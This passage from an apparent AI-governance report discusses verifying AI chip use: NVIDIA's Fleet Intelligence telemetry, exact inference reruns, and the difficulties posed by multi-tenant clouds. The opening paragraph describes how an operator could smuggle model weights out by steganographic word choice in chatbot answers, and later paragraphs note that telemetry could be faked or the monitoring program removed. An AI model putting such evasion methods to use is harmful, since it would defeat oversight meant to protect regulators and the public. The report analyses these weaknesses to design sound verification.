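A verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest operator can use that tolerance to send secret messages by choosing between words that are almost equally likely. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the best current checks leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second. A stolen or secretly trained model of one terabyte could then be sent out in less than three days, hidden in ordinary chatbot answers. This assumes that the operator controls every answer and the cluster works at full capacity,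 but even a hundredth of that rate would move the model in under a year.

Exact reruns now look more feasible. Inference can give identical results, bit for bit, on the same hardware with the same software and the same grouping of questions. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that gives the same results however the questions are grouped, apparently with little loss of speed. If an operator logged its software versions, settings, random seeds and groupings, a verifier could therefore repeat the work exactly. But these advances concern a single company running its own model, and they don't show that a verifier could repeat a training run on tens of thousands of chips. Even a partial rerun needs enough of the same hardware to reproduce the original conditions.

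### What NVIDIA has deployed

None of the schemes described so far is in regular use. The closest thing to a large, shared log of AI chips is probably Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA opened to all owners of its recent data-centre chips in May 2026. A program on each server sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. According to NVIDIA (2026), the program monitors the GPUs' power, temperature, clock speed, memory, errors and utilisation. It also monitors the server's processor, disks, network and drivers.

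The customer sees all this on a dashboard. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes an inventory report that customers can download, and says the service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting. A regulator or other outsider would have to get the data from the customer or from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also collects anonymous fault data from all its customers, and plans for future versions of the service to use it to predict failures.

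NVIDIA states that the program "only collects machine telemetry and state data". Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it reads a customer's code, model or prompts. It monitors containers, but NVIDIA's list doesn't specify whether that includes their names. The service therefore doesn't directly report what the workload is. A classifier might recognise training from readings of power and memory use, but NVIDIA doesn't advertise this use.

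NVIDIA first presented the service in December 2025 as optional and stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware for tracking them or switching them off. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* pointed out that an optional service would do little against smuggling, since a smuggler could decline to join. In 2026 NVIDIA began to require it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips.

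On 30 November NVIDIA extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The service then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, which isn't many given that Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000, according to customs records. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no starting date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company named no penalties.

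Some neoclouds have a good reason to accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales manager at a company with a Malaysian branch who would gladly install it if it helped customers get approval for their chips.

It is less clear how well the service can establish a machine's location. Customers sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, according to the user guide. A new machine has no zone until the customer assigns one, so the zone records what the customer declared rather than a measured location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software could also time messages between the customer's machines and NVIDIA's servers, which would locate a chip about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation, according to Tom's Hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about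 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network may have caused the delay.

The evidence about a chip's identity is stronger. Once a day, the program asks each Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip for a signed report of its firmware, and NVIDIA checks the report. A neocloud would find it very hard to fake a chip it no longer has. Older Hopper chips such as the H100 can join the service but don't get this check. NVIDIA describes signatures only for the firmware report, so the readings of power and use seem to depend on the honesty of whoever controls the server. The program's code is public, so customers can inspect it, but this also makes it easier for a dishonest customer to write a version that sends false readings.

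A regulator could use the service to check which chips are still where they should be, which is what investigators wanted to know about Megaspeed. If a chip reports every day for months and then stops, somebody can go and look for it. The service doesn't help with chips that are still in their boxes, and NVIDIA says it will keep inspecting customers' sites in person.

### Many tenants on the same machines

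NVIDIA's program has to run on the same server as the chip's driver. A tenant who rents bare metal from a neocloud controls that server and could remove the program. NVIDIA offers the service to tenants as well as owners, but the neocloud would have to require tenants by contract to leave the program running.

The more ambitious schemes have the same difficulty, but worse. Shavit assumes that one company owns the chips and trains the model. In a cloud, the fingerprints would be on the operator's chips, but only the tenant would have the training record. By the time the verifier asks for it, the tenant may have deleted it or gone out of business. The operator could truthfully say it never had the record, and the verifier wouldn't know whether it had found a violation or just a careless tenant.

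The gateway would work badly too, because Cankaya and colleagues designed it for a data centre whose traffic is mostly chatbot answers. Cloud tenants often encrypt their own traffic, so the operator would be storing a year of messages that it couldn't read, and each tenant would have to keep the keys. Tenants also have good reasons to send out things that a chatbot company wouldn't. Someone who rents chips to train a model will normally want to download the finished weights, and the verifier would have to rerun some of the training to check that they came from a permitted run.

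Reruns would also need a copy of every tenant's software, on the right hardware and with the right settings. With thousands of tenants updating their programs whenever they like, many checks would probably fail for innocent reasons. The secure facility for the reruns would hold the secrets of competing companies, making it an attractive target for thieves.

Most of these problems shrink if the rules cover only the few tenants with very large clusters, whose contracts could require them to keep training records and take part in reruns. A regulator could also have the operator and the tenant each send it a hash of their chip-hour records every night, so that neither could later change its own version without the other's help. A developer that runs its own data centre has no second company keeping such a record.
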